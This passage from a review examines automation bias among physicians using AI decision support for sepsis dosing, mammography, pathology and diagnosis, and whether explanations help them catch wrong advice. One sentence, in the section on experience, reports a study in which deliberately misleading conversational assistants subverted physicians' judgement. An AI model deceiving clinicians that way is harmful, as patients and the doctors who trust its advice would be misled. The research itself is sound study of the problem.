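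This may be less worrying than it sounds, because the physicians had just assessed the patient and chosen their own doses. They could compare the recommended dose with their own and spot an extreme one without rechecking the chart. Not rechecking would be more dangerous if the error were small and the clue were in the notes, for example if the program missed the heart failure of the man with pneumonia and recommended half a litre of fluid. The gaze data also come mainly from junior physicians, since only six of the 19 were senior, compared with about half of the whole group.

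Unsafe advice prompted physicians to ask for help. They wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. After safe advice, they wanted one in 36% of cases, which was not significantly lower than before. Junior physicians, those with less than five years in intensive care, asked far more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%). Juniors stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations themselves, but the difference was not significant. They either stopped or asked for help with 94% of unsafe recommendations, compared with 91% for seniors. A hospital that gave the program to juniors without a senior colleague on call would lose part of that protection.

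In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind after the physician had decided whether to stop the AI's recommendation. Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had decided to stop the unsafe recommendation but then let it go ahead. Two reversals are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where the physician may have trusted the nurse for years. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on the technology's benefits and limits, and on the legal position, might have prevented both reversals, but they did not test this.

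### Radiologists and a wrong category

Radiologists did much worse in an earlier experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The group sizes come from a Radiological Society of North America press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

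| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops in accuracy overstate the harm from wrong advice, because they also include the benefit of right advice. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done unaided. If the inexperienced group would have been right 60% of the time alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and right suggestions raised it by about 20. Even so, they misread about four in five images when the suggestion was wrong, which is a poor result for people whose job is to read such images.

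In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 cases. This is a good reason not to apply the figures to real screening. But the high error rate can't explain why the intensivists did better, because a third of the advice they saw was unsafe.

### Physicians with AI training

If physicians follow wrong advice because they don't understand how AI fails, teaching them should help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

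The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they wanted, consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

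Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored each answer for its list of possible diagnoses, its use of evidence and its proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

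The effect on the three flawed cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest, because both groups received the same advice on the other three. If they did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points across all six cases becomes about 23 points on the flawed ones. As with the mammograms, part of that gap exists because correct advice helped the other group. The trial had no group without AI, so the size of that part is unknown.

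The study also had no group without training, as Sánchez points out. The course did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice, but it may have made them less vulnerable to it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not.

### Sixty patients and a false label

In these experiments, nobody told the physicians whether they had been right. On a ward, a physician who follows bad advice may see the patient get worse and trust the program less next time. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this kind of learning in two online experiments with 223 physicians from various specialties.

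The physicians treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to an unproven drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

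In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive | Correct answer |
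|---|---|---|---|
| **Working drug: patients treated** | 89.3% | 55.7% | – |
| **Working drug: rated effectiveness** | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| **Useless drug: patients treated** | 78.3% | 36.8% | – |
| **Useless drug: rated effectiveness** | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians' own treatment choices made the label look accurate, which explains the first result at least in part. They treated about 27 of the 30 patients with the favourable label and 17 of the 30 with the unfavourable one. At the experiment's recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered. The physicians also left only about three patients with the favourable label untreated, too few to show how such patients would do without the drug.

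This explanation fails for the useless drug, because about 21 of the 30 patients in each group would have recovered with or without it. Physicians did not treat about 19 of the patients with the unfavourable label and could have seen most of them recover. They still rated the drug at 47 out of 100 for this group and 68 for the other. Physicians who had given the drug more often rated it higher, which would fit a habit of remembering treated patients who recovered and forgetting untreated patients who also recovered.

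Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the label may have been reasonable at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental or validated. That could justify the early treatment decisions, but it justifies the ratings at the end less well, because by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes.

Physicians would find it harder to learn whether advice is reliable when treating sepsis. The physicians in the experiment made one simple choice per patient and saw the result at once. An intensivist makes many overlapping choices, and the outcome may take days to appear and have little to do with the advice. If physicians struggle to detect a false label under the easier conditions, a hospital should not count on them to discover from their own patients that a dosing program is unreliable.

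### Ten seconds to count tumour cells

The last of these experiments used a real AI system that made its own mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first without AI and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimates. In each round, they judged half the images with a 10-second countdown running.

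On average, the AI made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without a countdown, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. With the countdown, they were off by 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the AI.

To find individual decisions that the AI had made worse, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one method of DNA sequencing requires. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. For example, if the true value was 30%, an expert who first estimated 35%, saw the AI's estimate of 15% and then chose 20% had changed a correct estimate to a wrong one. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI led an expert from a wrong estimate to a correct one. By this measure, harmful changes slightly outnumbered helpful ones, although the average estimate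 had improved.

The 7% makes overreliance look rarer than it was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Wrong advice could not have overturned a correct judgement in these cases, and Schemmer and colleagues' measure of self-reliance, described earlier, excludes them. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because experts can give different estimates for the same image two weeks apart. A third round without AI would have shown how often their estimates change anyway.

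### What differed between the experiments

The intensivists' results look much better than the others, but the researchers did not all measure the same thing. At Imperial, physicians only had to stop a dangerous dose, not find the best one. Radiologists had to choose the correct category, so some of those counted as wrong may have noticed the AI's error and then picked another wrong category.

The conditions differed too:

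| Experiment | Wrong advice | Own judgement before seeing it | Time limit | What physicians could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Extreme doses | Yes, just before | None | Patient, chart and monitor |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong category | No | None reported | The mammogram |
| Trial in Pakistan | Significant diagnostic errors | Not required | 75 minutes for six cases | Case description and reference sources |
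| Vinas and colleagues | Meaningless labels | No | None reported | Outcomes of earlier patients |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The AI's own misestimates | Yes, two weeks before | 10 seconds for half the images | The tissue image |

Time pressure is the only one of these conditions that researchers varied within a single experiment. The other explanations depend on comparisons between experiments that differ in several ways at once, or between physicians who differ in more than their experience.

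### Extreme and subtle errors

The intensivists most likely succeeded because the errors were so large. Festor and colleagues tested only safe advice and extreme doses, with nothing in between, and they acknowledge that using only extreme doses as unsafe advice may have inflated the share that physicians stopped.

The experiment on six difficult sepsis cases supports this explanation, because its critical care physicians were much less selective when the poor advice was merely inferior. But they also worked quickly and online, and saw the advice before deciding, so the size of the error may not be the only cause.

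An experiment could separate these causes by showing intensivists the same patient with advice that was too high by a quarter, by half or by a factor of three, and recording how large the error was when they began to object, but none of these researchers ran one.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Physicians at Imperial chose a dose before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with. This probably helped, but other evidence shows that choosing first isn't enough. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions and then saw what they believed was an AI's opinion. When that opinion was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29, while the practitioners' average confidence rose by 5.7 points.

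Clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, also gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In 1,300 assessments of ear images, they corrected 384 errors after seeing it and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the clinician's correct first diagnosis had agreed with the AI's, so wrong advice about the main diagnosis can't have caused the change.

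This leaves 13 cases in which a clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis that conflicted with the AI's. Clinicians kept such a diagnosis in at most 33 other cases, so when the AI contradicted a correct diagnosis, they abandoned it at least 28% of the time. They made few mistakes overall mainly because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with them. Neither study compared clinicians who decided first with clinicians who saw the advice from the start, so neither shows how much deciding first protects them.

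### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues provide the best evidence on time pressure, because they had the same experts work with and without a countdown, in random order. The experts' reliance on the AI, on a measure similar to weight of advice, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

The AI overturned the same number of correct judgements with and without the countdown (19 of 280). The resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 cases that varied widely, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance, so the evidence that the countdown increased harm is weaker than the evidence that it increased reliance.

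A 10-second countdown also doesn't reproduce the pressure of an intensive care shift well. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many cases. Alarms, telephone calls and other patients also disrupt an intensivist's thinking. The Imperial physicians worked without these pressures, so physicians on a busy ward might miss more unsafe doses. Still, a lack of time can't be the main reason for the poor results elsewhere. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and there was no report of time pressure on the physicians who saw 60 patients with false labels.

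### Experience

More experienced physicians usually relied less on the AI. Among the pathology experts, reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in experience (from under five years to five to ten, for example), so it would be about 0.18 lower in the most experienced group than in the least experienced. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong.

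*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found an even clearer difference by experience among nine readers of brain scans. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

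Researchers can't randomly assign experience, so these are comparisons between different physicians, often in very small groups. Physicians who rely less on AI also don't necessarily judge better. Professors in the ear study accepted 66% of the AI diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. But when the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was correct in only 11 of 26 cases.

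Experience may protect physicians only when it is relevant to the task. A senior radiologist has seen thousands of normal arteries that resemble an aneurysm. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments averaged more than ten years in practice, but none had seen the invented disease, and they made the same mistakes as members of the public in an earlier version of the task. Even relevant experience may not protect physicians from deliberate deception. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found that physicians often followed misleading assistants in neurocritical care without noticing anything unusual, and that experience gave no clear protection.

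### Knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it

Knowing about AI seems to make little difference. About a fifth of the Imperial physicians had experience of AI research, and this did not affect the main results. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, physicians who viewed AI favourably or thought the labels reliable did not treat patients significantly differently from the others. Together with the trial in Pakistan, these results give little reason to rely on an AI course as a hospital's main defence against wrong advice, though none of the studies compared taking a course with not taking one.

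One reason may be that incorrect advice from humans also misleads physicians. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A course on how language models fail would not change how physicians respond to confident advice in general.

### How hard the advice is to check

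Some wrong advice is easy to catch because the physician can check it quickly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez uses the same idea to explain why AI has helped physicians find polyps and tumours but did not help with open-ended diagnosis in the one randomised trial he identified. A mark on an image shows the physician where to look, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis because the studies he reviewed did not test it.

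This explanation fits most of the results here. An intensivist can compare an extreme dose with the usual range in seconds. A radiologist has to classify the mammogram again to check a suggested BI-RADS category, and a physician would have had to keep count of four groups of patients to check the false labels. The suggested half-litre of fluid for the man with pneumonia would be even harder to check, because his physician might not know whether the advice was right even after examining him and scanning his heart.

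*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides more direct evidence. In this later trial, 72 physicians trained to use AI received advice with errors in three of six cases. Those who also saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark and an estimate of each recommendation's accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who saw neither. The trial can't show which piece of information helped. The estimates gave physicians a reason to look harder at particular recommendations, though neither piece of information made the diagnosis itself easier to check.

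When a system misses something, it gives the physician no recommendation to check. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and its researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But the readers made the same kind of omission errors that Skitka described in the cockpit simulator, and an intensivist could make them too when a sepsis alarm fails to go off.

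## Do explanations help physicians judge the advice?

If physicians miss wrong advice because it is hard to check, showing them the reasons for it may help. Suppose a program recommends half a litre of fluid for the man with pneumonia, and its explanation leaves out his heart failure. His physician then has reason to doubt the dose. Nagendran and colleagues, in their 2024 eye-tracking paper, set out the steps by which this is meant to work: the physician sees an unsafe recommendation, reads the explanation, notices that something in it is wrong or missing, and rejects the advice.

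Regulators have similar hopes. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Act does not specify how much explanation this takes. The paper also describes cases in which explanations exposed errors. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign of imminent death. Some models that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image.

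However, researchers found those errors by studying the models without the time pressure of patient care. A physician has to judge one recommendation about one patient, often within minutes. An explanation that helps researchers find a model's errors may not help a physician make that judgment.

### Four types of explanation

The examples in this table are invented for the man with pneumonia.

| Type | What the physician sees | Example |
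|---|---|---|
| **Ranked features** | The findings that contributed most to the advice | Low blood pressure, high lactate, low urine output |
| **Similar past patients** | Earlier cases that resemble this one or influenced the advice | Three patients with pneumonia who received half a litre and survived |
| **Predicted outcome by dose** | The estimated result of the recommended dose and of the alternatives | Mortality of 30% with half a litre and 34% with none |
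| **Written rationale** | An argument in sentences | His pressure and urine output are low, so he probably needs more volume |

The meaning of a ranked list depends on how the developers calculated it. To explain one of the AI Clinician's doses, Nagendran and colleagues listed the five findings on which the patient came closest to the average for his state, the group of patients the program treats as alike. Such a list shows why the program put him in that group, but not why the group's dose is a good one. It also ranks his most typical findings highest. If he has a weak heart, unlike the others in his group, that finding will rank low even though it is the best reason to doubt the advice.

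Predicted outcomes bear more directly on the choice of dose. In reinforcement learning, the usual measure is the Q-value, the total reward the program expects if the patient receives action $a$ now and the learned policy governs every later dose:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s',s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Here $a^*$ is the recommended dose, and the other symbols are the same as in the AI Clinician's value formula. The gap $Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a)$ is the program's estimate of how much better $a^*$ is than dose $a$. A physician who sees a small gap knows that the program rates the two doses almost equally. But the gap comes from the same estimates as the advice. If confounding in the old records makes fluid look harmful, the program will recommend too little fluid and also show a large gap in favour of that dose.

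When the system shows similar patients, the physician can judge the comparison herself, provided the screen gives enough detail about them. A written rationale is the easiest explanation to read, but a language model can write a persuasive one for a wrong answer, and the text may not reflect how the model reached that answer. Many other explanations come from a separate method that runs after the model makes its prediction. Abgrall and colleagues warn that these methods only approximate the model and may rely on different features than the model did.

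### Ranked features and sepsis doses

In their 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for patients with sepsis who were described on a computer screen. After four practice cases, each doctor treated 12 patients. For some patients, they saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw the range of doses that physicians had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses along with the five ranked features. The researchers then compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

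The AI's recommendation changed prescriptions, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors who saw the recommendation prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw only the data. For doctors who also saw the explanation, the difference was 85 millilitres an hour. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. Doctors spent about as long on each case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), so they probably did not study it for long. Some commented that the features listed in the explanation made little physiological sense.

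The explanations could still have been useful despite the equal changes in dose. An explanation might lead doctors to shift their doses further towards good recommendations and less far towards bad ones, which would improve treatment but could leave the average change the same. The experiment, like the weight of advice, measured how far doctors moved but not whether they caught errors.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness from 1 to 5, with trainees averaging 2.2 and consultants 2.0. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely, and Nagendran and colleagues concluded that such ratings are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. However, a doctor might find an explanation useful because it persuaded her to reject the recommended dose, so the lack of correlation does not show that the doctors misjudged their own behaviour.

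### Four explanations on one screen

The 2024 paper tested all four kinds of information together on the screen: five ranked features, the three most influential training cases, the predicted change in mortality, and a sentence about the gap in Q-values. It uses the eye-tracking data from Festor and colleagues' simulated ward, so it adds detail to their results on unsafe doses but does not independently support them.

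Physicians glanced at each explanation an average of 94 times after unsafe advice and 75 times after safe advice. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study had too few physicians to detect a modest one. The test was also flawed because the explanations for any given patient were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. A genuine explanation of an unsafe dose might have contained something odd that the physicians could have noticed.

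Physicians' ratings again did not match where they looked. They gave the explanations as a whole an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the training cases only 1.4. Yet they looked at the training cases more, relative to their size on the screen, than at any other explanation, about six times as much as chance would predict. The training cases contained the most text, so they may have taken longer to read. Measuring gaze is more objective than asking for opinions, but it can't show whether physicians used what they read.

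### Heatmaps and biased models

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a larger experiment in JAMA, conducted outside intensive care. Unlike the sepsis studies, it had known diagnoses, deliberate errors and a comparison group without explanations. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients on general hospital wards. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' acute respiratory failure, which intensivists also see daily.

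The participants first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. For three of the six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

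| AI advice | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

The changes are relative to the 73% accuracy that participants achieved without AI. With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is wide, so the heatmaps could have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or reduced accuracy slightly further. Still, this is the best evidence here that a common type of explanation does not protect clinicians well.

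The result is surprising because some of the errors were visible in the heatmaps. Michigan Engineering describes a patient without pneumonia for whom the heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs, including bone features that reveal age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. To benefit from the heatmap, they had to notice the highlighted bone, work out that the model was using age as a shortcut, and then make the diagnosis themselves. Abgrall and colleagues note that such maps show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there. A model that relies on age can also still give the right answer, since an 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia.

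Explanations can also make people more willing to accept advice without reading closely. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment in which non-clinicians followed advice more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. In another experiment, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately bad recommendations for antidepressants.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

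With a heatmap or a list of ranked features, physicians have to work out the argument for themselves. A language model can write it out, which should make a bad step easier to spot. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in the radiology experiment mentioned earlier, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

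| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis only** | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| **List of five** | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2).

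Spitzer and colleagues attribute this gain to radiologists evaluating the advice better. Their figures support that view in comparison with the list of five, which radiologists followed far too readily, but not in comparison with a bare diagnosis. Radiologists who could read the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost none. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, they followed it 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. If they had been checking the steps, faulty ones should have made them more hesitant.

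Part of the gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it right more often. After the researchers adjusted for whether its diagnoses and explanations were correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. In those cases, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 96% with the list and 90% with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison discards the cases in which help mattered most. It does, but it also removes the clearest alternative explanation for their result, which is more accurate advice. GPT-4 is also well behind current models, and the results could change with a system that makes fewer or subtler mistakes.

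### Reasoning traces that physicians trust

Newer language models can search the literature, run clinical calculators and analyse images while they work. Developers call such systems agentic, and the visible record of their steps is a reasoning trace. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians review 315 cases, mostly from medical examinations and textbooks. The physicians compared traces from OpenAI's o3 model with and without its tools. They also ranked the final answers from both versions and an older model by how willing they would be to adopt them.

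The physicians preferred the agentic trace in 265 cases (84%), and in 90% of the cases about treatment, most often because the model cited literature or guidelines. However, the model's final answer was correct in only 110 of the 315 cases, so at least 155 of the 265 preferred traces led to a wrong answer.

The physicians might not have acted on all of those answers. They ranked the agentic answer first in 105 of the 110 cases in which it was right and in 49 of the 205 in which it was wrong, so their willingness to adopt it did depend on whether it was correct. Some of the 49 may have been the best of three wrong answers, because the physicians had to rank one first. The study shows that a visible search for evidence inspires trust, but because the physicians made no treatment decisions, it can't show how often that trust would lead them to treat a patient wrongly.

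### Explanations that disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about an alert that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For one patient, the first method's main factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm. The second method listed three factors, none of which matched that vital sign.

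The disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. They said they would examine the patient either way. That is sensible for an alert, which is only meant to draw attention to a patient, but a recommended dose may not prompt the same bedside review. All the alerts in the interviews were also correct, so the clinicians never had to decide whether a strange explanation meant a false alarm.

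Twelve of the 14 participants said agreement with their own thinking affected their trust. One senior doctor preferred the second type of explanation he saw because it fitted his "ground truth". An explanation can reveal a mistake by the system when it conflicts with an expert's view of the patient, but if it matches her view, it may only reassure her. That reassurance will be misplaced if she and the system have both overlooked the same thing.

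### Is checking easier than solving the case?

Defenders of explanations have a good reply to these results: most of the explanations did not make the advice easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of simply trusting the AI. Suppose the advice is wrong with probability $q$ and a mistake costs $L$. In a simplified version of their argument, with all costs in the same units, a person will check the advice if

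$$c_{\text{check}}+q\,c_{\text{solve}}<\min(c_{\text{solve}},\,qL)$$

Here $c_{\text{check}}$ is the effort of checking, and we assume for simplicity that a check catches every error. We add $q\,c_{\text{solve}}$ because a person who finds an error still has to solve the problem. If solving a case takes ten minutes and the advice is wrong one time in five, using the advice with a one-minute check takes three minutes on average. With a nine-minute check, the average is 11 minutes, so it would be faster to solve the case without the AI, though the person might be tempted to trust the advice without checking it.

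Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument on 731 online participants who had to find the true exit of a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted path did not change how often people followed wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones. The reduction was smaller when the AI instead gave written directions such as "left, up, right", which take more effort to check. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

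*In Search of Verifiability* applies the same idea to 29 comparisons from earlier research. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five comparisons where the explanation let people verify the answer. Explanations never clearly produced that result in the other 24, which include an earlier sepsis interface with ranked features. However, the classification came after the results were known, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement.

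The sepsis experiment with ranked features fits the argument well, because knowing that low blood pressure and high lactate influenced the program does not make it easier to check a recommendation to give half a litre of fluid. The radiology results may fit too. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words, more than three times the length of the case description, so a radiologist may have found it quicker to look at the scan again. The heatmap results fit less well, because clinicians still followed the biased models even though a highlighted bone takes only a moment to notice. A defender of the argument can answer that the heatmap exposed a bad reason without showing which diagnosis was correct. But if every failure counts as evidence that checking was too hard, no result could count against the argument. The maze experiments varied the effort of checking while keeping the advice the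 same, but none of these clinical experiments did.

Sepsis also differs from a maze because a physician often can't verify the best dose, however good the explanation. *In Search of Verifiability* describes a maze with three exits in which the task is to find the nearest. Showing the path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the person would still have to measure the other two. Showing the paths to all three would let the person compare them. The equivalent for the man with pneumonia would be predicted mortality for every dose, but his physician can't check those predictions the way she could check a path through a maze, so she would have to trust the model that produced them.

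The physician can, however, check the facts behind the advice. Yan and colleagues describe a young woman with a dangerously fast heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. The model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard drug. The agentic version looked up a guideline, found that adenosine can severely narrow the airways in such patients, and recommended verapamil. A physician can confirm the asthma in the notes and read the guideline in less time than it would take to review every possible drug. For the man with pneumonia, an explanation could list the three litres of fluid he has already had, the time of his last blood results and whether the program took his heart failure into account. None of this would prove that half a litre is the right dose, but it could show his physician within seconds that the program had used the wrong facts.

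## Why do physicians set aside AI advice that is right?

A physician has good reason to reject a program's advice to give the man half a litre of fluid if the program has overlooked his heart failure. But physicians also reject advice that would have helped. Studies in intensive care show how clinicians come to reject advice, but not how much good advice they reject, because researchers seldom know which advice was right in sepsis. The best evidence on that comes from diagnosis, where cases have known answers.

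### Four responses to a sepsis recommendation

The most detailed intensive care study is *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. Sivaraman, who also led the later work on reasoning cues, and four colleagues recruited 24 clinicians from one American hospital system: 15 attending physicians (the most senior group), three fellows and six advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician with data from 18,143 patients and renamed it "Sepsis-AI" in case participants knew of the controversy around the original.

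Each clinician thought aloud while deciding whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged the fluids and vasopressors of four real patients from the MIMIC-IV database. They worked from charts of each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment. For the first patient, they had no AI. For the second, they saw a one-sentence recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five findings that most influenced how the program classified the patient's state. For the fourth, the recommendation came with a bar chart of five possible treatments, ranked by the program's estimate of their value and coloured by how often clinicians had chosen them. The researchers had picked moments when the program's advice differed from the most common treatment, so they could expect clinicians to disagree with it often.

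Explanations improved clinicians' opinion of the AI but did not make them follow it more. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the chart of findings than with the bare recommendation, and rated its contribution to their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they chose the program's treatment about 42% of the time with every version of the advice, and 33% of the time with no advice. Each percentage comes from 24 decisions, so the difference is about two decisions. Clinicians also rated cases as harder with the bar chart than without AI. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the changes in ratings.

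From the recordings, the researchers identified four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Clinicians | What they did | Decisions the AI influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignore** | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time | 0 of 21 |
| **Rely** | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time | 6 of 6 |
| **Consider** | 3 | Either adopted the advice whole or decided alone | 3 of 9 |
| **Negotiate** | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected or postponed others | 18 of 36 |

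Clinicians who ignored the AI had usually made up their minds from the patient's history. One planned to give fluid to a young woman with a healthy heart and saw no reason to reconsider. The advice made some of them less sure of themselves even though they didn't use it. The three who considered the advice deferred to it when they felt uncertain and made their own decisions when they didn't. The two who relied on it often stressed that it was based on objective data. Both were attending physicians, and the researchers saw no link between behaviour and seniority.

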